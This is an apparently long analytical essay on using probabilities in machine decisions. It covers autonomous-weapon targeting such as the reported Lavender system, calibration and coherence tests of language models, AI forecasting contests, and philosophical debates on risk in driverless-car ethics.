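In April 2024, the magazine +972 published claims by unnamed Israeli intelligence officers that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said a check of several hundred of its selections had found about 90% to be correct. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. People approved the strikes, but officers said they sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a target.

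If the claim is accurate and the 10% error rate applied to everyone on the list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. This 10% is a share of the people flagged, unlike the 5% in the earlier example, which is a share of all civilians. A system that wrongly flags 5% of civilians can be wrong about 84% of the people it flags. The officers also said that the size of the list depended on where the army set the cut-off. A lower cut-off adds weaker cases, so an error rate measured at one cut-off may be too low for a lower one.

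### Certainty in military policy and the UN talks

Governments have mostly described the certainty they require in words rather than numbers. In 2013, US guidance for strikes outside active war zones required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and realistic tests against opponents who adapt, but it sets no maximum error rate.

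The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, objects that predictability is a matter of degree, so regulators need a way to decide how much is enough. The paper proposes a table that combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood. Because people assign these likelihoods subjectively, two regulators could rate the same weapon differently. To address this, the paper proposes rating the knowledge behind each number as strong, medium or weak. For example, a low probability of hitting the wrong target, based on weak knowledge, could count the same as a probability one step higher based on strong knowledge.

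This adjustment can matter a great deal, because in their illustrative table a serious harm with a likelihood below 20% counts as a negligible risk, and one step up it counts as high. But the steps are far too wide for weapons. A 15% chance of serious harm gets the same rating as a 0.1% chance, and a legal adviser would be unlikely to regard those as equivalent.

Blanchard and colleagues also suggest a formula for comparing a principle such as distinction with a military interest:

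W = (I × W₁) / (C × W₂)

Here I is how far the weapon interferes with the principle, C is the importance of the military interest in that situation, and W₁ and W₂ are the general weights the international community gives to each. A higher result favours protecting the principle. They decline to fill in the numbers, partly because people could see them as arbitrary. Arkin's table of acceptable harm did fill in numbers of this kind, and a weapon that applied the proportionality rule by itself would need them.

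A group of government experts in Geneva had a mandate to work out the elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons and report in 2026. The group's 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and for limits on a weapon's targets, area and duration of operation, but it set no required probability or maximum error rate. The limits on area and duration could still reduce mistakes, because people can judge the share of combatants more reliably for one place and one hour than for a whole campaign.

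## Language models that state their own probabilities

A language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, will give a probability for almost any event described in words, whereas a weapon's classifier gives probabilities only for the kinds of target its developers trained it to recognise. Designers may therefore be tempted to use a language model wherever a decision rule needs a probability and nobody has records to estimate it from.

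### Three ways to get a number

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose someone asks it for a yes or no on whether it will rain in Leeds tomorrow. If "yes" gets 0.72 and "no" gets 0.18, with the rest spread over other ways to begin a reply, the two answers rescale to 0.8 and 0.2. The 0.8 is a model probability for the next word, not for rain. It depends on the model's training data and on how its makers adjusted it afterwards. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that training on people's ratings of answers distorts these probabilities. Many companies do not release them.

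Another method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If 16 of 20 replies are "yes", the share is again 0.8. This is the observed frequency of "yes" replies, not of rainy days. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the replies are, can push the share towards 0 or 1 without adding any information about the weather.

The simplest method is to ask the model for a probability. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, objects that the reply is only more text, because the model has learned how people express confidence and not how often they are right. This is a good reason to test the stated probabilities, but it doesn't show that they are useless. Physicians also learn partly from other people's words, and the Leeds team had to run a trial to find out how good physicians' estimates were.

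The methods can give very different results. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares them on the same questions and finds that stated confidence is, on average, 25 to 60 percentage points higher than confidence from token probabilities and 60 to 78 points higher than the share of correct answers. One of the models, Gemma 3 4B, is very small by current standards and got only 15.7% of the questions right.

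### DeLLMa

*DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that put a language model's judgements into an expected-utility calculation. One of its tasks was to choose which fruit a farmer should plant. The system worked in four steps.

1. The model lists unknown factors that could affect the farmer's revenue, such as the weather, with a few possible values for each. A state is one combination of values, so five factors with three values each give 243 states.
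2. For every value, the model picks one of six phrases, from "very likely" to "very unlikely". A fixed table turns the phrases into numbers, which the program rescales to add up to 1 for each factor.
3. The program draws states at random according to these probabilities and pairs them with the possible actions. The model ranks small batches of the pairs by how well they serve the farmer's goal, and the program fits a utility to each pair from the rankings.
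4. The program averages the utilities for each action and picks the action with the highest average.

The designers' judgement enters at the second step, through the table of numbers and the assumption that the factors are independent. Drought and high fruit prices often occur together, but the program treats them as unrelated.

The utilities are also less informative than they look. The program fits them with a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that the model ranks pair i above pair j is

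e^(uᵢ) / (e^(uᵢ) + e^(uⱼ))

where u is the utility. The gap between two utilities therefore reflects how consistently the model ranks one pair above the other. A fruit that always earns slightly more can get a much higher utility than its rival, although the farmer would hardly notice the difference.

For the farm task, Liu and colleagues gave the model a US government report from September 2021 and checked its choices against the next year's prices and yields. For a second task, they gave the model 24 months of share prices and had it choose which stock to hold during December 2023. They compared DeLLMa with three simpler methods: asking GPT-4 directly, taking a majority vote of several replies, and prompting it to think through the unknown factors before choosing. DeLLMa did better on both tasks, with up to 40% higher accuracy. With its best settings, it chose the best fruit in 73.3% of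 problems and the best stock in 64.2%. OpenAI's o1-preview, a more advanced model that Liu and colleagues asked directly, scored 33.3% and 35.0%, while random choice would get about 30%.

These percentages rest on less evidence than the 120 problems in each task suggest. The farm problems are all the possible selections of two or more fruits from the same seven, in the same year. A method that picked the best fruit whenever it was available would solve 63 of the 120, even if it failed on all the others.

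Liu and colleagues also replaced each model's forecasts with equal probabilities for every value. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 60.0% to 58.3%, or two problems. Gemini 1.5 also solved two fewer problems, and Claude 3 solved ten fewer. For two of the three models, the probabilities therefore hardly affected the choice, and most of DeLLMa's advantage must have come from making the model compare actions state by state.

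### Forecasting systems and the Metaculus Cup

Newer commercial systems focus on forecasts and usually leave the decision to the customer. Companies such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen take a general language model and add a program that guides it through lengthy research. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's system how likely it is that the US rate of respiratory infections will halve by 2040. The system sent out helper programs to read websites and, after about five minutes, gave a probability of 7%. Its explanation was that several unlikely things would all have to happen, including medical advances against more than 200 viruses and wide public use of the results. There is no frequency for such an event, so the 7% is a judgement, and nobody can check it for years.

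Forecasting contests use questions that resolve sooner. In February 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus said that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027 (Metaculus, 2026). In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had matched top human forecasters on its own test, ForecastBench. On September 5, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth. The questions included the price of Brent crude and whether a hantavirus outbreak would infect at least five people who had not been passengers on a particular ship, according to Delo's *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce*.

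Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with Preseen, cautions that such tournaments are more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head tests. Luck also plays a part in who comes first among hundreds of entrants. But three AIs in the top five, together with the result from ForecastBench, would be hard to put down to luck. (The $1.94 million that one of Preseen's developers made from $35 on a prediction market is weaker evidence, because newspapers don't report on everyone who lost their $35.)

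Much of the advantage seems to come from research that people don't have time to do. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a system can do a week of the author's research in half an hour and can base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies. Its judged probabilities are therefore partly built from observed ones, and the system chooses the reference classes.

Contest questions are usually about whether something will happen, but a decision rule requires the probability that it would happen if someone took a given action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tried them about a year earlier. Experts there expect gradual improvement and think the systems are still behind the best people on such questions. Even a good conditional forecast may not be enough,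 because an action and an outcome can be correlated without one causing the other.

### Whether stated confidence matches the results

In laboratory tests of calibration, researchers usually ask a model a question and then ask how likely its answer is to be right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models this way, including GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be.

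The LifeEval test takes its true probabilities from official US life tables. The prompt gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model then guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. For the one-year range, the models stated 34.2% on average, but the true figure was 9.6%. Over the whole test, models trained to reason at length before answering did far better than ordinary chat models. They stated 53.5% on average when the true figure was 54.2%, while the chat models stated 66.5% when it was 52.8%.

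ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. They used a Brier score that counts only the chosen answer. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% gets

0.25 × (1 − 0.25)² + 0.75 × (0 − 0.25)² = 0.1875

Five of the models did worse than this. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester, who had internet access and a minute per question.

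A low score can reflect accuracy as well as calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on 82.7% of the questions. If it had stated 82.7% every time, it would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.143. Its actual score was lower, so its stated probabilities must have partly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, which a decision rule needs.

### Whether the probabilities fit together

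The simplest test of coherence is whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) describes such a test of a version of Gemma, using dice. When the researchers asked about an event and its opposite in the same prompt and let the model reason first, the two probabilities almost always added up to 1. They were also more accurate than those from separate prompts. A designer can easily get this kind of coherence, but only for events that appear in the same prompt.

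Current models mostly pass this test even with separate prompts, as Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, found with seven of them. He then set a harder one. In one of his items, a newspaper has reported that a textile factory will not close, and the newspaper may be careful or careless. The probability that the factory closes should equal the average of the probabilities in the two cases, weighted by how likely each case is. With the correct numbers this is

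0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each of the five numbers in a separate conversation and compared the direct answer with the sum. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the average gap was less than 2 percentage points. For Claude Haiku 5.5, it was equivalent to about 9 points near a probability of one half.

He also asked some questions in three wordings. The gaps for GLM 5.3 mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but much more of it stayed the same across wordings. This part of the error made its probabilities too high on some questions and too low on others, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount would not remove it.

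In every model, answers were less accurate when the gap was larger. An operator who does not know the truth could therefore use a large gap as a signal to have a person review the case. Replacing the direct answer with the sum would be a poor remedy, because for every model the sum was closer to the truth in fewer than half of the cases.

Two models also made a mistake that would matter in a decision rule. One question gave a table of batteries and asked how likely a battery was to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly. DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 0.6735, the share of slowly charged batteries in the table that had kept their capacity. That was higher than the right answer, 0.605, because technicians had mostly chosen slow charging for batteries from the better production line. Driving records mislead in the same way when drivers brake mainly in dangerous situations. The mistake was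 rare, with DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM 5.3 each making it once, on the same item.

Potash's results do not extend to rare harms. He left out items whose main probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9, since small gaps there would prove little. An average gap of 2 percentage points is also four times the braking threshold of 0.005.

The research organisation LawZero wants to train a model directly for this kind of coherence. Its proposed Scientist AI would make predictions but not act, and its training would penalise probabilities that do not fit together. The seven models in Potash's test had no such training. Even a perfectly coherent model could give wrong probabilities, as could a person who satisfies de Finetti's conditions.

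### Whether models act on the numbers they state

A model's stated probability may have little to do with what it does. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested this with GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks, including heart disease and diabetes. They asked the models for the probability of the disease in one conversation and for a diagnosis, which the models could decline to give, in another. If the stated probability captured everything a model had gathered from the patient's data, also knowing its diagnosis would not help predict the disease.

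Adding the decision improved the prediction in all 16 combinations of model setting and task, by the main statistical test. The effect was modest for the stronger models. The prediction error fell by about 5% on average for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and by 15% for Llama. A model's decisions can thus contain information about the patient that its stated probability leaves out.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether models follow a decision threshold. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For every case they used 16 prompts, 12 of which expressed four thresholds in three ways. If missing a case is r times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is

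t = 1 / (r + 1)

so r = 4 gives 20% and r = 19 gives 5%. A prompt could state the threshold itself, state the costs of the two mistakes, or offer a bet with the matching odds. Someone who maximises expected utility would act alike on all three.

Smolin and Wilder show that, of three models, GPT-5.6 Terra used thresholds that most closely followed its instructions. The thresholds of the weaker Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B followed instructions less closely and changed with the wording of the prompt. Models often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt described the action as a bet. For the best models in the study, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

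The probability a model states can vary from one run to the next. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A machine that queries the model only once may therefore act differently on identical evidence when the stated probability is near its decision threshold.

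Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, as it moved through a simple maze. They used its internal activity to estimate where it "believed" it was, and its moves to estimate which positions it preferred. Given these estimates, the average value lost by not taking the best move fell from 0.467 to 0.268 when the model reasoned first. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but moved into the wall anyway. The averages are less convincing than these examples because the estimated preferences predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves without reasoning, in a maze with four possible moves, so part of the measured gap may come from errors in the estimate.

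None of these experiments tests how a model would make a moral choice about dividing risk between people, such as a cyclist and a passenger. Smolin and Wilder told the models how much worse one mistake was than the other, so the models did not have to make that moral judgment. The results are evidence that a strong model can apply a given threshold, at least down to 5%.

### What recalibration can repair

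If a model is consistently overconfident, its users can correct its stated probabilities without changing the model. They collect past cases with known outcomes, compare the stated probabilities with how often the events occurred, and adjust later probabilities to match. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant T chosen to fit the past cases. With T = 2, a stated probability of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1).

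The correction works when the errors follow a stable pattern, but it cannot add information. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the extreme case of a model that states its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Such a model's probabilities are calibrated but useless for telling cases apart, like a forecast that repeats the yearly share of rainy days every day. Even after Yamin and colleagues recalibrated the stated probabilities in their medical tests, the decisions contained information that the corrected probabilities lacked.

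A correction can also fail when the mix of cases changes. Suppose a model that states 0.8 is right 90% of the time on easy cases and 60% on hard ones. If the past cases were half easy and half hard, recalibration turns 0.8 into 0.75. In a new setting where every case is hard, the model is right only 60% of the time, but a rule with a threshold of 0.7 would still act whenever the model states 0.8. The hard-easy effect that Michael and colleagues found makes this failure likely, because new situations are often hard.

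For rare harms, there may be too few outcomes to fit a correction. The chat models in LifeEval also rounded 91% of their stated probabilities. Like experts who answer in whole percentages, they may give the same 1% to dangers above and below a threshold of 0.005, and recalibration cannot then separate those dangers.

Forecasting companies can gather outcomes unusually fast by giving a model a snapshot of old data and having it forecast events that have since happened. These tests are fair only if the model did not learn the outcomes in training, so Metaculus prefers questions that nobody can answer yet. The tests also cover only questions that have already resolved. To correct the 7% forecast for halving respiratory infections by 2040, FutureSearch would have to use an adjustment calculated from questions with early answers, such as those about elections and oil prices, and someone would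 have to judge whether a 14-year medical project belongs in the same reference class.

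## Whether uncertain estimates change what a machine ought to do

Forecasting systems, driverless cars and weapons all use probabilities that a reasonable person could dispute. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a moral problem or only a technical one. Lundgren (2021) describes two approaches in *Ethical machine decisions and the input-selection problem*. On the standard approach, ethicists should judge how good or bad each outcome is by considering imaginary cases in which everything is certain. The theory of rational choice then covers cases in which a machine has only probabilities. On the uncertainty approach, exposing someone to a risk raises moral questions of its own, which nobody can answer by studying cases without risk. Lundgren defends the uncertainty approach, as does the philosopher of risk Sven Ove Hansson.

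The dispute about cars began with trolley problems. In the original, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless the driver steers it onto a track where it will kill one. Writers on driverless cars have adapted it to cases where a car must hit one person or another. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, lists three objections that he and Jilles Smids made to relying heavily on such cases. The cases leave out most of what matters in real traffic, they ignore who is responsible for the crash, and they treat the outcome of each choice as certain, although designers must make most of their decisions under uncertainty.

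### Keeling's defence of idealised cases

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, answers the objection about uncertainty with orthodox decision theory, on which the car should maximise expected utility using its own credences as the probabilities. Keeling thinks trolley cases help only to set the utilities, because they isolate one feature of an action and show whether it matters. In one of his cases, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. The car can brake and let the motorcyclist kill the pedestrians, or drive into the motorcyclist and save them. Keeling thinks the car may brake, so he concludes that it matters whether the car does the harm or only allows it, as well as how much harm there is. He argues that this remains true when outcomes are uncertain, and that there is no point in calculating expected utility before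 deciding what utility is. He compares trolley cases to the ideal gas law, which is useful for real gases although no gas is ideal.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks trolley cases are irrelevant, but trolley cases may still not be enough. Thoma's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* describes a widely discussed problem for expected utility. Suppose that one of two people will be harmed whatever the machine does, and that either harm would be equally bad. Picking one of them has the same expected utility as tossing a fair coin, but the coin seems fairer. Keeling defines outcomes very broadly, so he could count "the victim had a fair chance of escaping" as part of the outcome and give it a value. But a case in which every outcome is certain cannot help him set that value, because nobody in it is given a chance of escaping. He can keep the expected utility formula, but he needs to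 study risky cases to find the values to put in it.

Lundgren notes that Keeling himself seems to have taken a different view in his doctoral thesis of 2020.

### Lundgren's three reasons

Lundgren begins with moral questions about risk that rational choice theory does not settle: whether people have a right not to be exposed to it, and whether it matters how fairly risks and rewards are distributed. He adds that the right speed for a car depends on how reliably it can recognise and avoid pedestrians, so someone has to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable in each situation.

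The example about speed is weaker than the questions. In the earlier braking example, the threshold of 0.005 followed from the relative harm of braking and of a collision, so nobody had to decide separately how much uncertainty was acceptable. A designer could choose a speed in the same way, by slowing the car until any further delay would do more harm than it prevented. Questions of fairness are harder to answer this way. The Munich planner's two paths had the same total expected harm, and only a term for equality of risk distinguished them.

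Lundgren's second reason is missing information. If three factors, A, B and C, matter morally but the machine can detect only A and B, it will treat two situations that differ only in C as the same, even with a perfect moral theory. In his example, a car must hit either a child or an adult. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that the car ought to spare the child unless the adult is a grandmother. A car that cannot tell grandmothers from other adults will hit the adult even when she is a grandmother.

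A defender of the standard approach can say that the car did what it ought to do on its evidence, like Jill when she prescribes the drug that relieves John's complaint without curing it. Designers can also allow for facts the car cannot detect. Suppose the harm of hitting an ordinary adult is 8, a child 10 and a grandmother 12. If g is the share of adults who are grandmothers, the expected harm of hitting the unidentified adult is 8 + 4g. If g is below one half, this is less than 10, so the car should spare the child.

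That reply covers only the gaps that designers know about. If nobody has thought of factor C, nobody can give it a probability. Lundgren argues that any rule for such cases involves a moral choice about how much ignorance to accept. He is right, but the car cannot make this choice during a drive. Designers and regulators have to make it beforehand, for example by limiting the car's speed or keeping it off certain roads.

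Lundgren also objects that philosophers often assume abilities no car has. Derek Leben, for instance, imagines a car that can estimate each person's likelihood of survival in every outcome. A principle written for that car may be useless for a real one. This is a fair criticism of particular proposals but not of the standard approach itself, whose defenders could start from what cars can do. The technology has also moved closer to Leben's assumption, since the Munich planner calculates a rough probability of serious injury for everyone nearby.

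Lundgren mentions a middle position in a footnote but sets it aside for simplicity. On this view, risks need moral evaluation, but we can evaluate them once, separately from each situation. A planner with a fixed weight for equality of risk works this way. Lundgren's example about speed does not rule this position out, so it deserves more attention than he gives it.

### The input-selection problem

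A car would need more data to recognise grandmothers. Lundgren considers a simple image analysis that looks for old women, but this would miss young grandmothers and include old women who have no grandchildren. Facial recognition linked to a suitable database could do much better, but it would make every car part of a mass surveillance system that tracks passers-by without their consent. The input-selection problem is to choose which data a machine needs to decide well enough, and which are acceptable given the harm of using them.

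Leaving out openly sensitive data doesn't solve the problem, because researchers have predicted people's politics and sexuality from their Facebook "likes". Extra inputs also tend to make a model larger and harder to explain, and they take time to process. A car with fewer inputs may therefore brake in time when one with more inputs would still be processing them. Lundgren wants ethicists to compare the available designs and ask how much added certainty matters, for example when the probability that a person has some property is at least 0.99 rather than only at least 0.8.

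Savage's general method for such questions, which Baron mentions, is to compare the expected utility of deciding with the information and without it. Suppose that the probability of a collision is 0.002 in half of a car's encounters and 0.008 in the other half, and the car cannot tell which is which. The average is 0.005, exactly the braking threshold, so the expected harm is 1 whether the car brakes or not. If the car could tell them apart, it would carry on in the safer encounters, with an expected harm of 0.4, and brake in the others, with a harm of 1. The information would therefore reduce the average harm from 1 to 0.7 per encounter, and designers should do without it if collecting it does more than 0.3 units of harm per encounter.

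The same method clearly counts against having machines recognise grandmothers. With the harms above, and if one adult in ten is a grandmother, recognising them would prevent only 0.2 units of harm per dilemma. Such dilemmas would be very rare, but the surveillance needed to recognise grandmothers would be constant.

Decision theory can therefore represent the input-selection problem if loss of privacy can be weighed against other harms. Lundgren points out that weighing harms against benefits in this way is itself a moral exercise. Keeling could accept this, since he leaves the value of outcomes to ethics. Lundgren's more important point is that philosophers have been studying too narrow a decision. They ask what a car should do with the information it has, but its designers also choose what information to give it.

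### Risk attitudes and moral proxies

Thoma argues that the reasonable attitude to risk can also change because designers choose for thousands of cars at once. In one of her examples, an automated rescue centre can send a team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. The expected numbers are 1 and 1.5, so a machine that maximises expected lives saved always chooses the second accident. Thoma thinks that many people would choose the first, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. Choosing the first seems even easier to defend if the chance of saving three is only 34%, although the expected number at the second is still slightly above 1.

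Expected utility theory allows some caution about money, as in the earlier choice between a gamble and a sure $9.50, because each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. But the third life saved matters as much as the first, so this explanation isn't available to the rescue centre. Thoma calls caution that goes beyond the value of the outcomes "pure" risk aversion. The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a theory that permits it. For an option with two possible outcomes, its value in her theory is

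u(worse) + r(p) × (u(better) − u(worse))

where p is the probability of the better outcome and the function r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the risky rescue is worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, less than the 1 for the certain rescue.

Thoma's other example is closer to the decisions a car makes. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing a person who is stumbling at the roadside. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. The expected number of deaths is 0.003 if it stays and 0.002 if it changes lanes. She still expects many people to stay in the lane, because that rules out killing two people.

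Risk aversion less clearly explains this choice. With r(p) = p², staying has a value of about −0.006 and changing lanes about −0.004, so Buchak's formula also favours changing lanes, because squaring roughly doubles the weight of both small risks. To prefer staying, a person would need to exaggerate the 0.1% much more than the 0.3%. Some people may instead be reluctant to swerve into danger. Baron describes omission bias, a preference for harm that comes from inaction over a smaller harm that someone causes directly.

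The choice looks different to someone setting a policy for many cases. Over 100 independent rescues, always choosing the certain option saves 100 people. Always choosing the risky one saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Over 100,000 lane decisions, the expected death toll is 300 if cars stay in their lane and 200 if they change lanes, with about a 0.7% chance that changing lanes leads to more than 250 deaths. A designer who preferred the "safe" options would almost certainly cause more deaths.

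Thoma's "moral proxy problem" is the question of whom a machine should act for. If a car acts for its user, she argues, it should be able to adopt the user's caution, perhaps through a personal risk setting. If it acts for designers or regulators, it should be neutral about risk. Cautious cars would cause more deaths in total, but neutral cars would sometimes make choices that their users would reject, and it seems unfair to hold those users responsible. Thoma also uses the problem to argue against Keeling's division of labour, because decision theorists alone cannot settle which attitude to risk is right.

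The conflict arises only in rare, serious choices. Thoma accepts that even an individual may have reason to be neutral about risks they take very often. A car makes so many ordinary braking decisions that its user also benefits from a good long-run average.

Thoma's argument for neutrality also assumes that the probabilities are exact and the cases independent. Repetition averages out luck but not an error that every car shares. Suppose the designers think the chance of a fatal crash when changing lanes is equally likely to be 0.02% or 0.18%. The average is still 0.1%, and the expected number of deaths is still 200. But the policy would now lead to about 40 deaths or about 360, so it has a 50% chance of being worse than staying in the lane. Changing lanes may still be the better policy, but designers can no longer defend it by saying it is almost certain to save lives.

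### When programming an act differs from performing it

Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, reject the principle that we should program a machine to do whatever an impartial person ought to do in the same situation. Programming gives the machine a disposition, which can have effects of its own. The machine may act on it many times or never. Suppose the police announce that robots will respond to every kidnapping with lethal force, even though this would kill the hostages. If the threat prevented all kidnappings, it might be permissible to program the robots this way, although it would be wrong to order such an attack during a real kidnapping.

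They also base an argument on what programmers do not know. Three unconscious patients, with blood types A, B and AB, have a disease that will reach one of three equally likely stages. Each stage kills two of the patients and spares the one with the matching blood type. A drug reverses these outcomes, killing the patient who would have survived and saving the other two. A medical robot can give the drug to all three patients or to none.

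If a doctor knows the stage, giving the drug means killing an identified person to save two others, which most people think is wrong. But someone who programs the robot beforehand knows only that the drug will cut each patient's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3. Francis and Karhu think the programmer may have the robot give the drug, even though the stage will be known when the robot acts. They think the programmer's information matters to the justification, whereas Lundgren is mainly concerned with the machine's information.

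One objection is that if you would make the same choice whatever you found out, you should make it now. The doctor would refuse to give the drug whatever the stage, so the programmer should refuse too. Francis and Karhu answer by imagining a separate drug for each patient. Giving the first patient his drug halves his risk and affects nobody else, so a doctor who doesn't know the stage should give it. The same is true of the other two patients, and giving all three drugs has the same result as giving the shared one.

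The philosopher Johann Frick has a different objection. He thinks a procedure is permissible only if every step, including any that a machine carries out, can be justified to each person at the time. Francis and Karhu reply that a machine isn't a moral agent, so once people have justified programming and deploying it, there may be no later human action to justify. This reply is weaker if someone can still switch the machine off, because that person has a choice to justify. One of Francis and Karhu's answers is to limit the claim to programs that nobody can override.

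The medical case will not persuade utilitarians that programming and acting differ, since they think it right to kill one person to save two even when the doctor knows who will die. For everyone else, the case's relevance to cars depends on whether the same people share the risks and the benefits. All three patients gain from the robot's program, but a pedestrian who never rides in a driverless car gains nothing from a program that protects the car's occupants by endangering pedestrians, even if its designers don't know who will be hit.

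Designers also cannot ignore a situation just because any one car is unlikely to meet it. Francis and Karhu calculate that if each car in a fleet of 100,000 has a 0.01% chance of ever meeting a certain dilemma, the probability that none of them meets it is only about 0.0045%.

### Rules for a range of probabilities

Sometimes designers can justify only a range of probabilities. Suppose they can say only that the probability of a collision is between 0.002 and 0.008. If braking does 1 unit of harm and a collision does 200, the expected harm of carrying on is between 0.4 and 1.6 units. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, and these rules lead to different choices.

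| Rule | 0.002 to 0.008 | 0.001 to 0.006 |
|---|---|---|
| Use the midpoint of the range | tie | carry on |
| Minimise the highest possible expected harm | brake | brake |
| Minimise the largest possible regret | tie | carry on |
| Permit any action that is best somewhere in the range | either | either |

Regret here is the extra expected harm of an action compared with the best action for a given probability. In the wider range, braking and carrying on have the same maximum regret of 0.6, which occurs at a probability of 0.002 for braking and 0.008 for carrying on.

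The worst-case rule, which minimises the highest possible expected harm, is similar to the robust method that Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tried for aircraft. It is attractive when a mistake could kill someone, but it makes a car brake whenever the top of the probability range is above 0.005, however low the rest of the range is. The car therefore brakes more often when its designers know less. If the true probability in the second range is 0.0035, needless braking adds 0.3 units of harm to each decision.

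When every action endangers someone, the worst-case rule also affects who bears the risk. Suppose a car must pass close to either a pedestrian or a cyclist, who would suffer equal harm if hit. The probability of hitting the pedestrian is between 0.001 and 0.009, and that of hitting the cyclist is 0.006. Under the rule, the car passes close to the cyclist because 0.006 is less than 0.009, even though the midpoint of the pedestrian's range is only 0.005. The cyclist faces the danger because the car can predict a cyclist's movements more precisely, which hardly seems a good reason.

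Baron thinks uncertain estimates need no special rule. Most people would rather bet on drawing a ball of their chosen colour from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture. Baron calls this a matter of perception, a feeling that information is missing. The feeling changes if someone points out that the ball will come from the top layer of the first urn, whose mixture is also unknown. It also changes if a coin toss after the draw from the second urn decides which colour wins, because the chance of winning is then clearly one half. Baron therefore recommends acting on the average of the probabilities one thinks possible. Rules that avoid probabilities often amount to treating them as 0 or 1, which is usually a worse guess.

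The urn is an easy case because nothing favours red over black, but there is no similar reason to treat 0.005 as the right average for a range of 0.002 to 0.008. A designer who thinks in ratios could say that the true value is as likely to be twice 0.004 as half of it, and choose 0.004 as the best guess. The car would then carry on, whereas at 0.005 the two actions tie. Baron could reply that designers should use their best judgement. This is reasonable when the stakes are low, as they are here, since neither action can be worse than the other by more than 0.6 units.

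Baron's exceptions also matter for machines. One applies when a regulation limits a probability. If a bridge may have at most a 2% chance of collapse, its builder needs to know how likely a better-informed estimate is to exceed that limit. The designers of a planner with a maximum acceptable risk may be in the same position. Baron also warns against trusting a judgement that wishful thinking has probably distorted. A company eager to release its car has reason to suspect its own low estimates of risk.

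### Hypothetical retrospection in a library

Hansson's alternative to maximising expected utility is hypothetical retrospection, in which the decision-maker imagines looking back from each way an action could turn out and asks whether the choice would still be defensible. In his example, someone can take an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. A person who tosses the coin and loses can still say that it was a good chance to take, whereas a person who takes the apple has to admit to having passed up an excellent chance of a holiday. The procedure therefore favours the coin, without anyone having to decide how many apples a holiday is worth.

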